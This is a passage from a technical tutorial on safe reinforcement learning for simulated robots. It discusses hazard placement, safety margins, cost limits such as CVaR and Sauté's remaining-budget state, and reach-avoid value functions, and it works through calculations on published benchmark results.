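For the pendulum, one solution is to move the unsafe set. If it ran from 55° to 65° with the same margin, the hazard region would run from 10° to 110°. Standing upright would then incur no cost, and arriving from the positive side at 10° per step would incur a cost of 5.0. The motor could still bring the rod up from the negative side without the rod entering the region.

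Another solution is to end the episode when the agent reaches the goal, if the task does not require it to stay there. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) defines its tasks this way. Its pendulum reaches the goal as soon as it crosses upright, and only costs up to that moment count. That pendulum has no unsafe set, and its cost measures energy use, but the same rule would remove the standing cost from the safe pendulum.

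### Hazards between the start and the goal

Placing the hazard on the route instead of at the goal avoids the standing cost. Both papers by Sootla and colleagues use the static point goal task from earlier work by Yang and colleagues. A large fixed circle lies in front of the goal, and the Point robot has to drive around it. In the *Sauté RL* version, the robot starts at a random position and the episode ends when it reaches the goal.

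The detour is usually short even when the circle is large. For a circle of radius $R$ midway between a start and a goal that are each a distance $D$ from its centre, the shortest route around it has length

$$2\sqrt{D^2 - R^2} + 2R\arcsin(R/D).$$

With $D = 1.5$ m and $R = 0.7$ m, the shortest path around the hazard is 3.33 m, 11% longer than the straight line. The agent can therefore avoid the hazard completely and still earn most of the reward, which is not possible in the upright pendulum task.

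Sootla and colleagues report these results from training on this task with a cost limit of 20. The first three methods are based on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which is closely related to PPO.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52 |
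| Sauté | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 |

Sauté earned about 4% less reward than the unconstrained agent and almost eliminated the cost, so safe routes were available. The constraint did little to steer CPO and the Lagrangian method towards these routes, because the unconstrained agent was already under the cost limit.

The average cost was so low partly because the robot starts at random positions, and the hazard lies on the direct route from only some of them. If crossing the hazard takes about 52 steps and other episodes have no cost, an average of 16.18 means that the unconstrained robot crossed it in about 31% of episodes. A hazard's placement therefore affects the average cost through both how often it blocks the route and how long it takes to cross.

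A hazard centred exactly on the direct route can also make learning harder, because the routes to its left and right are equally good. Many policies choose actions from a bell-shaped distribution around a single average, and the average of "steer left" and "steer right" is to drive straight through the hazard. Moving the hazard slightly to one side, or varying the starting position, breaks the tie.

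A hazard on the route is a fair test of avoidance only if the agent can get past it. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also tested Fetch, a simulated robot arm that must move its tip to a target. They placed the centre of the unsafe region midway between the start and the target, measured along one horizontal axis, and extended the hazard region around it by a quarter of the distance from start to target.

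If the region is bounded only along that axis, as the description suggests, it forms a slab across the whole workspace. Every route to the target then passes through it, so the arm can reduce its cost only by crossing faster or by not reaching the target. This would fit the reported results, in which the safest algorithm also earned the lowest reward. A sphere at the same midpoint would have tested whether the arm could go around the hazard.

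So and colleagues use barriers that the robot cannot go around but can pass under or over. In their task for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the head must not be above a height of 1.3 between 0.95 and 1.05 along the track. The goal is at 2.0 along the track and a height of 1.4, so the robot has to duck and then straighten up. In the task for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, neither foot may be below a height of 0.25 between 2.45 and 2.55 along the track, so the robot has to step or jump over the strip.

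Both barriers are only 0.1 wide, so a fast robot could pass straight through one between two checks and appear to have cleared it.

### Random layouts and starts inside a hazard

With Safety Gym's random layouts, the designer does not know in advance where the hazards will be relative to the start and the goal.

Safety Gym gives each object a keep-out distance and rejects any layout in which the centres of two objects are closer together than the sum of their keep-out distances. In a made-up example, a hazard has a radius of 0.2 m and a keep-out distance of 0.25 m, and the goal has a radius and a keep-out distance of 0.3 m. Their centres must be at least 0.55 m apart, so the gap between their edges is at least 0.05 m. If the designer reduces the hazard's keep-out distance to 0.15 m, the two circles can overlap by up to 0.05 m. To guarantee that the goal is clear of the hazard, the designer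 must choose keep-out distances that add up to at least the sum of the two radii plus any desired margin.

Spacing rules for pairs of objects do not guarantee a safe route through the whole layout, because several hazards can satisfy every rule and still surround the goal with gaps too narrow for the robot. Sootla and colleagues chose fixed hazards for this reason. Their method aims to keep every episode within the limit, and they did not want unsolvable layouts to affect the results.

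How much unsolvable layouts matter depends on the cost limit. If one layout in 50 forces the robot to spend at least 20 steps in a hazard, the lowest possible average cost is 0.4 per episode. That makes almost no difference under a limit of 25, but it makes a limit of zero impossible to meet.

Starting the robot inside a hazard causes the same difficulty, because some cost is then unavoidable. Safety Gym starts the robot outside the hazards, as So and colleagues point out, but their own version can also start it inside one. If the robot is equally likely to start anywhere in a circular hazard of radius 0.2 m, it is on average 0.067 m from the edge, so at 0.02 m per step it needs an average of at least 3.3 steps to leave. With hazards covering 11% of the floor, as in the Safety-Gymnasium layout described earlier, such starts would add about 0.4 to the average cost per episode.

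The effect on So and colleagues' measure of success could be larger. They count an episode as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without ever being in the unsafe set. If hazards covered 11% of the floor and every starting position were equally likely, no policy could succeed in more than 89% of episodes.

Starting training episodes inside a hazard can still be useful, because it gives the cost critic examples that a cautious agent would rarely collect and lets the robot learn how to get out. During evaluation, the designer can report episodes that start inside a hazard separately, so that unavoidable violations don't hide avoidable ones.

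### What carries over from potential-field navigation

Robotics researchers met similar problems long before constrained reinforcement learning became common. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed steering a robot with an artificial potential field, in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. The potential is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,d_g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\Big(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\Big)^2 ,$$

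where $d_g$ is the distance to the goal, $\rho$ is the distance to the obstacle, and $k$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the attraction and the repulsion. The second term applies only within a distance $\rho_0$ of the obstacle. At every moment the robot moves in the direction in which $U$ falls fastest.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, listed the main weaknesses of this approach. The robot can get stuck in dead ends, fail to pass between closely spaced obstacles, and oscillate near obstacles or in narrow passages. Ge and Cui (2000), in *New Potential Functions for Mobile Robot Path Planning*, studied another problem, where an obstacle close to the goal prevents the robot from reaching it.

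The last problem most resembles the safe pendulum. The attraction falls to zero at the goal, but the repulsion from a nearby obstacle does not, so the two balance away from the goal. Suppose the goal is 0.2 m in front of a wall, with $k = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\rho_0 = 0.5$ m. A robot that approaches from the open side stops about 0.12 m short of the goal (calculated from the formula). Similarly, the pendulum's reward is almost flat at upright, while its cost has a constant slope there, so the best resting position is tilted away from upright.

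Ge and Cui solved this by multiplying the repulsion by a power of the distance to the goal, so that it disappears at the goal. A similar change works for the pendulum. Multiplying the cost by $|\theta|/20$ within 20° of upright makes the cost zero at upright and leaves it unchanged in the unsafe set. At 10° per step, arriving from the positive side would still cost about 3.7, compared with 0.3 from the negative side. A designer should only do this if the goal is actually safe, because near the radioactive source it would leave a real dose out of the cost.

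Dead ends are less of a problem for an agent that maximises long-run return, because it can accept a temporary loss. Suppose a robot in a dead end is 1 m from the goal and must back away 1 m before driving 2 m to reach it. A potential-field robot stays where it is. A learning agent rewarded for the distance gained towards the goal loses 1 and then gains 2, so leaving is worthwhile.

Discounting can bring the problem back. At 0.02 m per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, backing away loses 0.79 in discounted reward and the later progress regains only 0.77, so the robot does slightly better by staying put. At $\gamma = 0.995$, backing away is better by 0.34. A large enough bonus for reaching the goal also solves the problem; So and colleagues use a reward of 20 at the goal and, in some experiments, add the potential-based guidance described earlier.

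The table compares the two kinds of robot, assuming that the learning agent has found the best policy for its objective.

| Problem | Potential-field robot | Agent that maximises long-run return |
|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck in a dead end | Yes | No, unless discounting makes the way out too expensive |
| Failing to pass between close obstacles | Yes | Only if costs in the gap outweigh the reward for passing |
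| Oscillating near obstacles | Yes | Not inherently, since it can take its speed into account |
| Stopping short of a goal near an obstacle | Yes | Yes, if it has to stay there and the cost is high enough |

An agent that is still learning can fail in more of these ways, because training improves its policy in small steps and the agent may never find the way out of a dead end. In So and colleagues' experiments, the competing algorithms rarely reached the goal safely when the only reward was at the goal.

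Guidance towards the goal can also point to the wrong place. For HalfCheetah, So and colleagues print a function that measures the distance to Hopper's goal, which is 2.0 along the track at a height of 1.4. HalfCheetah's own goal is 5.0 along the track at a height of 0. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if the code contained the same error, the function would guide the robot towards a point 0.45 short of the strip it is supposed to cross.

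## How wide to make the hazard region

The upright pendulum incurred a cost because its designers put a 45° margin around an unsafe set that began 20° from upright. Any margin under 20° would have left the goal outside the hazard region. A margin protects against errors in control, sensing and learning, but it also reduces the space available for the task.

### What a margin buys and what it costs

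Without a margin, the hazard region has the same edge as the unsafe set, so when a robot is moving along that edge, any steering error towards the unsafe set causes a violation.

The table shows the effect of widening the region around a circular patch of radius $R = 0.2$ m. The robot aims for the edge of the region, and its closest distance varies around that edge with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The start and the goal are on opposite sides of the patch, each 1 m from its centre. The last column assumes a second patch of the same size, with its centre 0.7 m from the centre of the first. All the figures are calculated.

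| Margin | Passes that touch the patch | Shortest route | Area of the region relative to the patch | Gap between two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.04 m | 1 | 0.30 m |
| 0.05 m | 16% | 2.06 m | 1.6 | 0.20 m |
| 0.10 m | 2.3% | 2.09 m | 2.3 | 0.10 m |
| 0.15 m | 0.13% | 2.12 m | 3.1 | Closed |
| 0.20 m | 0.003% | 2.16 m | 4 | Closed |
| 0.40 m | Almost none | 2.37 m | 9 | Closed |

On open floor, a moderate margin adds little to the route's length. The first 0.15 m reduces violations from one pass in two to about one in 740 and adds 8 cm to the route. Widening the margin from 0.15 m to 0.40 m adds another 25 cm and prevents almost no additional violations.

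A margin also gives the robot an earlier warning. With a 0.15 m margin, a robot heading for the patch at 0.02 m per step incurs a cost for about seven steps before reaching it. Near misses also incur a cost, so the cost critic can learn from episodes without violations. A perfect critic would not need this warning, so it matters most early in training and again once violations have become rare.

The drawback of a margin is greater in a crowded room, because each region's area, $\pi(R+m)^2$ for a margin $m$, grows with the square of its radius. The eight patches in the Safety-Gymnasium layout described earlier cover 11% of its 3 m square without a margin and up to 34% with a 0.15 m margin, or less if the enlarged patches overlap.

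### Closed passages and robots that stay put

Two hazards of radius $R$ whose centres are a distance $D$ apart leave a gap of

$$D - 2(R + m).$$

The gap closes when the margin $m$ reaches $D/2 - R$, which is 0.15 m for the pair in the table. If the cost depends on the distance from the robot's body instead of its centre, this limit shrinks by the robot's radius, so a robot of radius 0.1 m can use the gap only if the margin is below 0.05 m.

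A robot can still drive through a closed gap, but it is penalised for doing so. With a margin of 0.2 m, a robot driving down the middle spends about 19 steps inside the hazard region, although its centre never comes closer than 0.15 m to either patch. This safe route therefore receives about the same penalty as an unsafe route through the middle of a single patch with no margin, which takes 20 steps.

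Whether the robot goes through the gap depends on the multiplier. If it earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, and the goal is 2 m away through the gap, crossing is worthwhile only while the multiplier is below about 0.1. Above that, a robot with no other route does better by staying put.

A wide region also raises the multiplier quickly at the start of training, before the robot has learned how to reach the goal. In the room with eight patches, a 0.15 m margin raises the cost of wandering evenly for 1,000 steps from about 110 to as much as 340. With a cost limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier would rise by about 0.9 per update without the margin and up to 3.2 with it. If the robot responds by standing still outside the region, its cost is zero and the multiplier falls by only 0.25 per update, so undoing a single rise of 3.2 takes about 13 updates.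 With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls under this update rule, so the robot may never start moving again.

### Tests of fixed widths

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) tested six margins on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to move it towards a changing target, along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. In the other two, the agent fires thrusters to steer a spaceship to a fixed target, through a corridor in one task and a diamond-shaped arena in the other, so the ship has momentum. An episode ends as soon as the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

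The agent received a penalty at every step it spent within a distance $M$ of the boundary. In the ball task, the penalty was 1 and the reward is at most 1 per step. In the spaceship task, the penalty was 1,000, equal to the one-time reward for reaching the target. The researchers ran ten training runs for each value of $M$: 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23.

A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at all six margins. Violations showed no clear trend as the margin widened, and the best margin differed from task to task. The researchers compared rewards only for the best margin on each task. That margin improved the reward on both ball tasks but worsened it on both spaceship tasks, where the totals were highly negative.

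The geometry partly explains this. The line, the cube's sides and the corridor's width all measure 1, so the widest margin covers 46% of the line or the corridor and 84% of the cube. The ball's targets appear between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, so this margin also covers 10% of the targets on the line and 27% in the cube (calculated from the published dimensions). The agent has to incur a penalty to reach these targets.

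The spaceship may also have scored better by crashing than by leaving the penalised band. A ship that needs ten steps to leave the band but only three to hit the wall loses about 10,000 by leaving and 3,000 by crashing, because the crash ends the episode. Reaching the target after leaving regains at most 1,000. A wider band takes longer to leave, so widening it could increase the number of crashes.

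These results are weaker evidence about constrained methods, which adjust the weight on the cost during training instead of fixing it in advance. Dalal and colleagues also counted violations throughout training. An untrained agent will commit some violations however wide the margin is, because it has to enter the band before it can learn to avoid it.

A margin worked much better when it triggered a correction to the action. Dalal and colleagues added a *safety layer*, which predicts a safety signal such as the ball's position one step ahead and changes the action as little as possible to keep that signal within a limit. If $\bar c$ is the current signal, $C$ is its limit, $\mu$ is the intended action and the vector $g$ is the learned effect of the action on the signal, the corrected action is

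$$a = \mu - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top \mu + \bar c - C}{g^\top g}\Big).$$

For example, if a ball is at 0.88 and $g = 0.08$, an intended velocity of 1 would take it to 0.96, past the limit of 0.9. The formula reduces the velocity to 0.25, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9. The limit included a margin of 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship.

With this layer, no run on any task had a violation during training. That count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to fit the model, some of which could end in violations. The method depends on a good linear prediction. When Zhao and colleagues tried the same kind of layer in Safety Gym, it did not reduce violations.

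Other researchers have used much wider regions without testing the width. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) assign a cost of 1 to each step in which a four-legged robot's torso is within 1.8 units of a wall, a distance that partly allows for the legs. In another of their tasks, a two-legged runner incurs the cost within 2.0 units of an object moving ahead of it. A wide region does less harm in this task. If the runner cannot get past the object, its long-run speed depends on the object's speed, and the width only determines how far behind the runner has to stay.

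### Hazards of different sizes

Resizing the hazard itself changes the region's area in a similar way, but it also changes which states are unsafe. Zhao and colleagues tested their action safeguard in Safety Gym with hazard radii of 0.15 and 0.30. Doubling the radius doubles both the hazard's width and the average length of a straight path across it, so a robot that ignores hazards should spend about four times as many steps inside them.

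The safeguard had nearly 1% of the violations of unconstrained PPO, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still had violations at a cost limit of zero. The paper reports its final figures as fractions of PPO's on the same task. PPO's cost should rise with the radius, so these fractions don't measure how much harder the larger hazards were. If PPO's violations quadrupled, for example, an algorithm's fraction could halve while its number of violations doubled.

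### A margin found by automatic search

He and colleagues compared several hand-set margins with a cost function they found by evolutionary search. The only hand-set margin they report as reaching zero violations, labeled "3x", did so with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The evolved cost function also reached zero violations and earned much more reward.

The paper's text does not define what the 3 multiplies, which makes the result hard to reuse. If it multiplies the hazard's radius, each region covers nine times the area of its hazard. The regions in the room with eight patches would then have a combined area of 9.05 m² on a 9 m² floor, so a large loss of reward would be unsurprising. If it multiplies a smaller margin, the regions could be far narrower.

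The search could set both the width of the margin and how the cost varies within it. Each candidate network had eight hazard-sensor readings as inputs, four hidden units and one output. This gives $8 \times 4 + 4 = 36$ parameters in the first layer and $4 + 1 = 5$ in the second, or 41 in total.

The researchers scored each candidate by the original cost after training, averaged over the two algorithms, and kept the best five of the 50. If more than five reached zero violations, they kept the five of those with the highest reward. They altered the parameters by adding random noise or multiplying them by a random factor. No candidate in the first generation reached zero violations, but an increasing number did in later generations.

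The search took about 54 hours with half of the candidates training in parallel, compared with 3.8 hours for an ordinary experiment on the same task.

The winning cost, mapped across robot positions, forms a ring around the hazard. He and colleagues interpret this ring as an extra margin and note that it resembles a learned control barrier function. The network received no speed reading, so the cost is the same for a fast robot and a slow one if their sensor readings match. The network's output comes from a sigmoid function, which is always above zero, and this helps explain why neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to zero.

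The researchers ran the search on one task, in which the Point robot had to reach goals among hazards, and then tested the best candidate unchanged in other settings.

| Test | CPO with the evolved cost | PPO-Lagrangian with the evolved cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point, with pillars instead of hazards or a box to push | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Car | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Doggo, the four-legged robot | Failed to learn the task | Zero violations |

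CPO also failed to earn meaningful reward on Doggo with the original cost alone, so the evolved cost probably did not cause that failure. He and colleagues conclude that such a cost can help only when the underlying algorithm can learn the task.

They note that they searched with only two algorithms and that others may need a more cautious cost. They also note that the evolved function depends on the features of Safety Gym, so a designer with a different environment would have to run the search again.

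The comparison with hand-set margins favours the search because the search evaluated 50 candidates per generation and used reward to choose among the safe ones. He and colleagues suggest that this selection may explain the higher reward. A search over just the width and height of a simple ring, with the same selection rule, would show whether the neural network improves the results. He and colleagues object that hand-set margins require knowing the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it, which they consider unrealistic in practice. But their search uses the original cost to score every candidate, so it needs a simulator that can detect violations.

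### Calculating the margin from the robot

A designer who knows the robot's brakes and sensors can calculate a margin instead of searching for one. A robot driving straight at a hazard at speed $v$ needs its stopping distance, plus the distance it travels in one time step before it can react, plus an allowance for sensing error:

$$m = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\Delta t + e,$$

where $a$ is the braking limit, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $e$ is the largest error in the measured distance. The table uses $a = 1$ m/s², $\Delta t = 0.04$ s and $e = 0.02$ m, which are invented values. The gap is the one between the two patches described earlier.

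| Speed | Stopping | One step | Sensing | Margin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.020 m | 0.008 m | 0.020 m | 0.048 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.045 m | 0.012 m | 0.020 m | 0.077 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.020 m | 0.020 m | 0.165 m | Closed |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.500 m | 0.040 m | 0.020 m | 0.560 m | Closed |

Adding the largest possible errors is safe but pessimistic when the errors are independent. If sensing and steering errors have standard deviations of 0.02 m and 0.05 m, the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.054 m. Three times that is 0.16 m, whereas adding three standard deviations of each gives 0.21 m.

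A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the robot's highest speed, so a robot that can reach 1 m/s would need 0.56 m around every patch, even when it is moving slowly. If the margin grows with the current speed, the gap stays open at speeds up to about 0.47 m/s, and the robot can learn to slow down to pass through it.

The margin is less restrictive still if it uses only the speed towards the hazard. A robot driving along the centre line of the gap at 0.5 m/s is hardly approaching either patch by the time it is between them. With this margin, it never comes within 0.12 m of the hazard region, so it can drive through without slowing down. This assumes that the robot holds its course. If it might slide sideways, $e$ should include the steering error.

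The safety index used by Zhao and colleagues produces a margin of the same kind, equal to $k$ times the approach speed. They chose $k = 2.54$ seconds for a two-jointed arm working near a wall. With links 1 m long and joint speeds of at most 0.1 radians per second, the tip moves at up to 0.2 m/s, so the largest margin is about 0.5 m (calculated from the published dimensions). They sampled 100 states at each arm position and found that every sampled state had a safe action with $k = 2.54$, but many had none with an arbitrary choice of $k = 0.1$. The smaller value gives a margin of only 0.02 m at full speed, which starts too late for the arm to respond.

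A margin that grows with speed also weakens the incentive to rush across a hazard, but does not always remove it. With the values in the table, a robot driving through the centre of a patch incurs a cost for about 40 steps at 0.3 m/s and 24 steps at 0.9 m/s. Above that speed, the number of steps begins to rise. Without a margin, it would fall from 33 to 11 over the same range and keep falling at higher speeds. The agent also needs its speed as an input, because the margin depends on it.

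### Changing the width during training

A designer can also start with a wide margin and shrink it as the policy becomes more reliable. The wide margin keeps an inexperienced robot further from the hazard and gives the critic more examples, while the narrower final margin leaves passages open. However, the robot may learn to stand still before the margin shrinks. It will then not discover that a passage has opened unless it keeps exploring, and the multiplier may still be high from the earlier stage.

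Starting with a narrow margin and widening it avoids this problem, because the robot learns its routes first, but it causes more violations during training. Those may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Whether the margin widens or narrows, the critic needs time to adjust after each change, because its estimates are still based on the old region. Neither He and colleagues nor Dalal and colleagues tested a changing margin, so these arguments are based on how the algorithms work.

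More recent work by Kwon and colleagues adapts a margin to measured prediction errors, though the margin is part of their action filter, described earlier, rather than the cost function. The filter compares its past predictions with what happened and uses the errors to set an allowance $\Gamma$. In the basic version of this technique, called *conformal prediction*, a designer who accepts a 2% failure rate and has 99 past errors sets $\Gamma$ to the 98th smallest. The adaptive version adjusts $\Gamma$ as conditions change. If friction drops and the predictions get worse, the margin widens, and it narrows again once the model has adapted.

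Kwon and colleagues set the failure rate at 2%. They prove that if the error allowance holds at that rate and a safe action is always available, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most 2%. That still permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Their full method increased the running time per episode by about 5% to 45%, depending on the robot and the task (calculated from their timings).

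The filter typically checks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer periods. This can be too short for a robot with weak brakes. At 0.5 m/s, the robot in the table above needs about 13 steps to stop, so an action can pass a two-step check and still make a collision unavoidable. Even with accurate predictions, the clearance that the filter checks would have to include the stopping distance.

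A designer could use the same adaptive allowance in a cost function by assigning a cost wherever the clearance is smaller than the allowance. The cost would then change whenever the prediction model changed, even if the robot's behaviour stayed the same. The total cost could therefore fall because the robot was driving more safely, or only because the hazard region had shrunk.

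## Adding up costs over time and setting the limit

Once the hazard region is right, the designer still has to decide how to add up its costs. The limit usually applies to the average cost per episode, so a limit of 25 permits an agent that incurs 25 in every episode, or one that incurs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

### Limits on the mean, the tail, the episode and the step

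Let $X$ be the total cost of one episode and $L$ the cost limit. A stricter alternative to limiting the mean of $X$ is to limit its average over the worst share of episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\nu\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ X-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

The best $\nu$ is the threshold that separates the worst share, $1-\alpha$, from the rest. The second term adds the average excess over that threshold within the worst share. If ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 80 and 120, the worst share at $\alpha = 0.8$ is the last two episodes, which average 100. The formula gives the same result. With $\nu = 80$, only one episode exceeds the threshold, by 40, so the expected excess across all ten is 4, and $80 + 4/0.2 = 100$.

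The table compares these ten episodes with the two agents described above. All the figures are calculated from invented costs.

| Ten episodes | Mean | Worst 20% | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in each | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The mixed costs above | 25 | 100 | 120 |
| 0 in nine, 250 in one | 25 | 125 | 250 |

A limit of 25 on the mean cost permits all three, but the same limit on the worst 20% of episodes, or on every episode, permits only the first.

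A per-step limit restricts the cost at each moment instead of the total. For an indicator cost, any limit below 1 forbids the hazard region. For a depth cost, the limit sets how deep the robot may go. The two robots described earlier both have a total cost of 2.0, but with a limit of 0.05 m, the one that stays 0.01 m inside a patch for 200 steps meets the limit and the one that drives through the centre exceeds it.

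Whether to limit the mean cost depends on the type of harm. A limit on the mean suits wear on a fleet of robots, where light wear on one robot can offset heavy wear on another. It does not suit radiation doses to people, because a low dose for one person does not reduce the harm to someone else who receives a high dose.

Tail limits need more data than mean limits, because a batch must contain 100 episodes for even one to fall in the worst 1%. The notation for the tail level can also mislead. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues print the formula above and set $\alpha = 0.01$, which would average the worst 99% of episodes and come close to the ordinary mean, but their estimator averages the worst 1%. Anyone who copies the setting into code that follows the formula will lose most of the protection against the worst episodes.

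### Letting the agent see what remains

An agent can make good use of its cost limit only if it tracks how much cost it has already accumulated. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues illustrate this with two paths to a goal that cross inside a hazard. Each path stays within the limit, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it.

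Suppose the limit is 25. The first path costs 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the second costs 5 before and 20 after. The higher-cost route from the crossing is also the faster one. If the robot's position, heading and speed at the crossing are the same on both paths, a policy that receives only those inputs has to choose its actions in the same way whether the cost so far is 20 or 5.

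| Choice at the crossing | Total after the first approach | Total after the second approach |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the slow way out | 25 | 10 |
| Always take the fast way out | 40 | 25 |
| Take the fast way out only if 20 remains | 25 | 25 |

The first choice is safe but wastes time, and the second exceeds the limit on one of the two approaches. If both approaches are equally common, a policy that picks the first or second choice at random has a mean cost of exactly 25, so it satisfies a limit on the mean even though one episode in four has a cost of 40. Only the third choice uses the full allowance in every episode, and it requires the robot to track the cost it has accumulated.

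Sauté adds this information to the state. The remaining allowance $z$ starts at $L$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Because costs are never negative, an episode meets its limit exactly when $z$ never falls below zero. While $z \ge 0$ the agent earns its normal reward, and once $z < 0$ it receives a penalty $n$ at every step instead. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem in which every episode must meet the limit. The method changes only the environment, so any standard algorithm can then train the policy.

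Discounting would make an unused allowance grow over time, because later costs count for less. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an unused allowance of 10 becomes 27 after 100 steps (calculated from the update). Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c = 1$ in all their Sauté experiments, so $z$ is the limit minus the cost so far.

They tested Sauté with three algorithms on the pendulum, using five training runs and 100 test episodes per run. All of Sauté's episodes stayed within the limit of 30, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some episodes. The table gives their results for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to avoid an unsafe region, with a limit of 10.

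| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| The same, with a limit on CVaR | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |

CPO and the two Lagrangian methods met the limit on average, but more than one episode in ten exceeded it. The CVaR method did worse than the ordinary multiplier, though this is weak evidence against tail limits because none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task. On the Point robot's static goal task, where the limit was 20, the CVaR method reduced the average cost to 0.93, but 1% of episodes had a cost above 33. Sauté also had a few episodes over the limit in the Safety Gym tasks, so the guarantee for the ideal policy does not fully hold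 for a trained one.

Removing $z$ from the state on the double pendulum greatly reduced both reward and cost. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the policy was hedging by leaving a margin below the cost limit. On the single pendulum, removing $z$ mattered much less, because every episode started from nearly the same position, which made the accumulated cost predictable.

Having $z$ as an input also lets one policy work with several limits. Policies trained with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 worked at limits of 40 and 80 without retraining, and exceeded the limit in fewer episodes than policies trained only at a limit of 60.

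After the allowance runs out, the agent receives the penalty $-n$ at every step whatever it does, so a robot that exceeds its limit at step 200 of 1,000 has no reason to avoid hazards in the remaining 800 steps. Making the penalty larger for each further violation would restore the incentive.

### Raising the limit during training

In a later paper, Sootla and colleagues introduce Simmer, which starts training with a strict limit and gradually raises it to the final value. They combined Simmer with PID Lagrangian, whose multiplier responds to the current size, trend and running sum of the excess cost. In Safety Gym, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The table compares this with PID Lagrangian at a fixed limit of 25.

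| Task | Reward, rising limit | Reward, fixed limit | Unsafe steps in training, rising limit | Unsafe steps in training, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 1.77% | 2.51% |
| Point, Button | 10.4 | 10.5 | 1.83% | 2.56% |
| Car, Goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 1.78% | 2.55% |
| Car, Push | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.44% | 2.01% |

The rising limit reduced the share of unsafe steps during training by roughly 30%, and the final costs were similar. The schedule itself would produce most of this reduction. If training spends equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average limit is 17.5 per 1,000 steps, or 1.75%, so an agent that tracks its limit closely would come close to the measured values. The experiment shows that the algorithm can follow a rising limit with little loss of reward on most tasks, but it gives less support to the idea that early strictness teaches the agent to learn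 more safely.

The versions with a rising limit also received the remaining allowance as an input. On the pendulum, that input alone nearly eliminated violations of the average limit with PPO-Lagrangian, which had trouble converging without it. Sootla and colleagues conclude that a schedule may be unnecessary for average limits on simple tasks. When the limit applied to every episode, two versions of Simmer that adjusted the schedule automatically reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but both still had an initial burst of them.

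### Judging a path by its worst moment

If a single collision is unacceptable, the designer may care only about the robot's smallest clearance. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) adapts reinforcement learning to this measure, which comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. The critic estimates the smallest future value of $g$, the function that is positive in safe states, and the policy is trained to maximize that value.

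Without discounting, the value would satisfy $V(s) = \min\{g(s), \max_a V(s')\}$, where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. For a robot driving straight at a wall, this value is the clearance left after full braking, which is the control barrier function derived earlier. The critic can therefore learn stopping distances from a cost function based on position alone.

The undiscounted equation is hard to learn from because it can have false solutions. If a parked robot stays in the same state, the equation becomes $V = \min\{g, V\}$, and any number at or below $g$ satisfies it. A critic that started with an estimate of −5 would never correct it. Fisac and colleagues solve this with a discounted version, which Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, restate as a learning update. In terms of states, it is

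$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now $V = g$. In general, each update shrinks the difference between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

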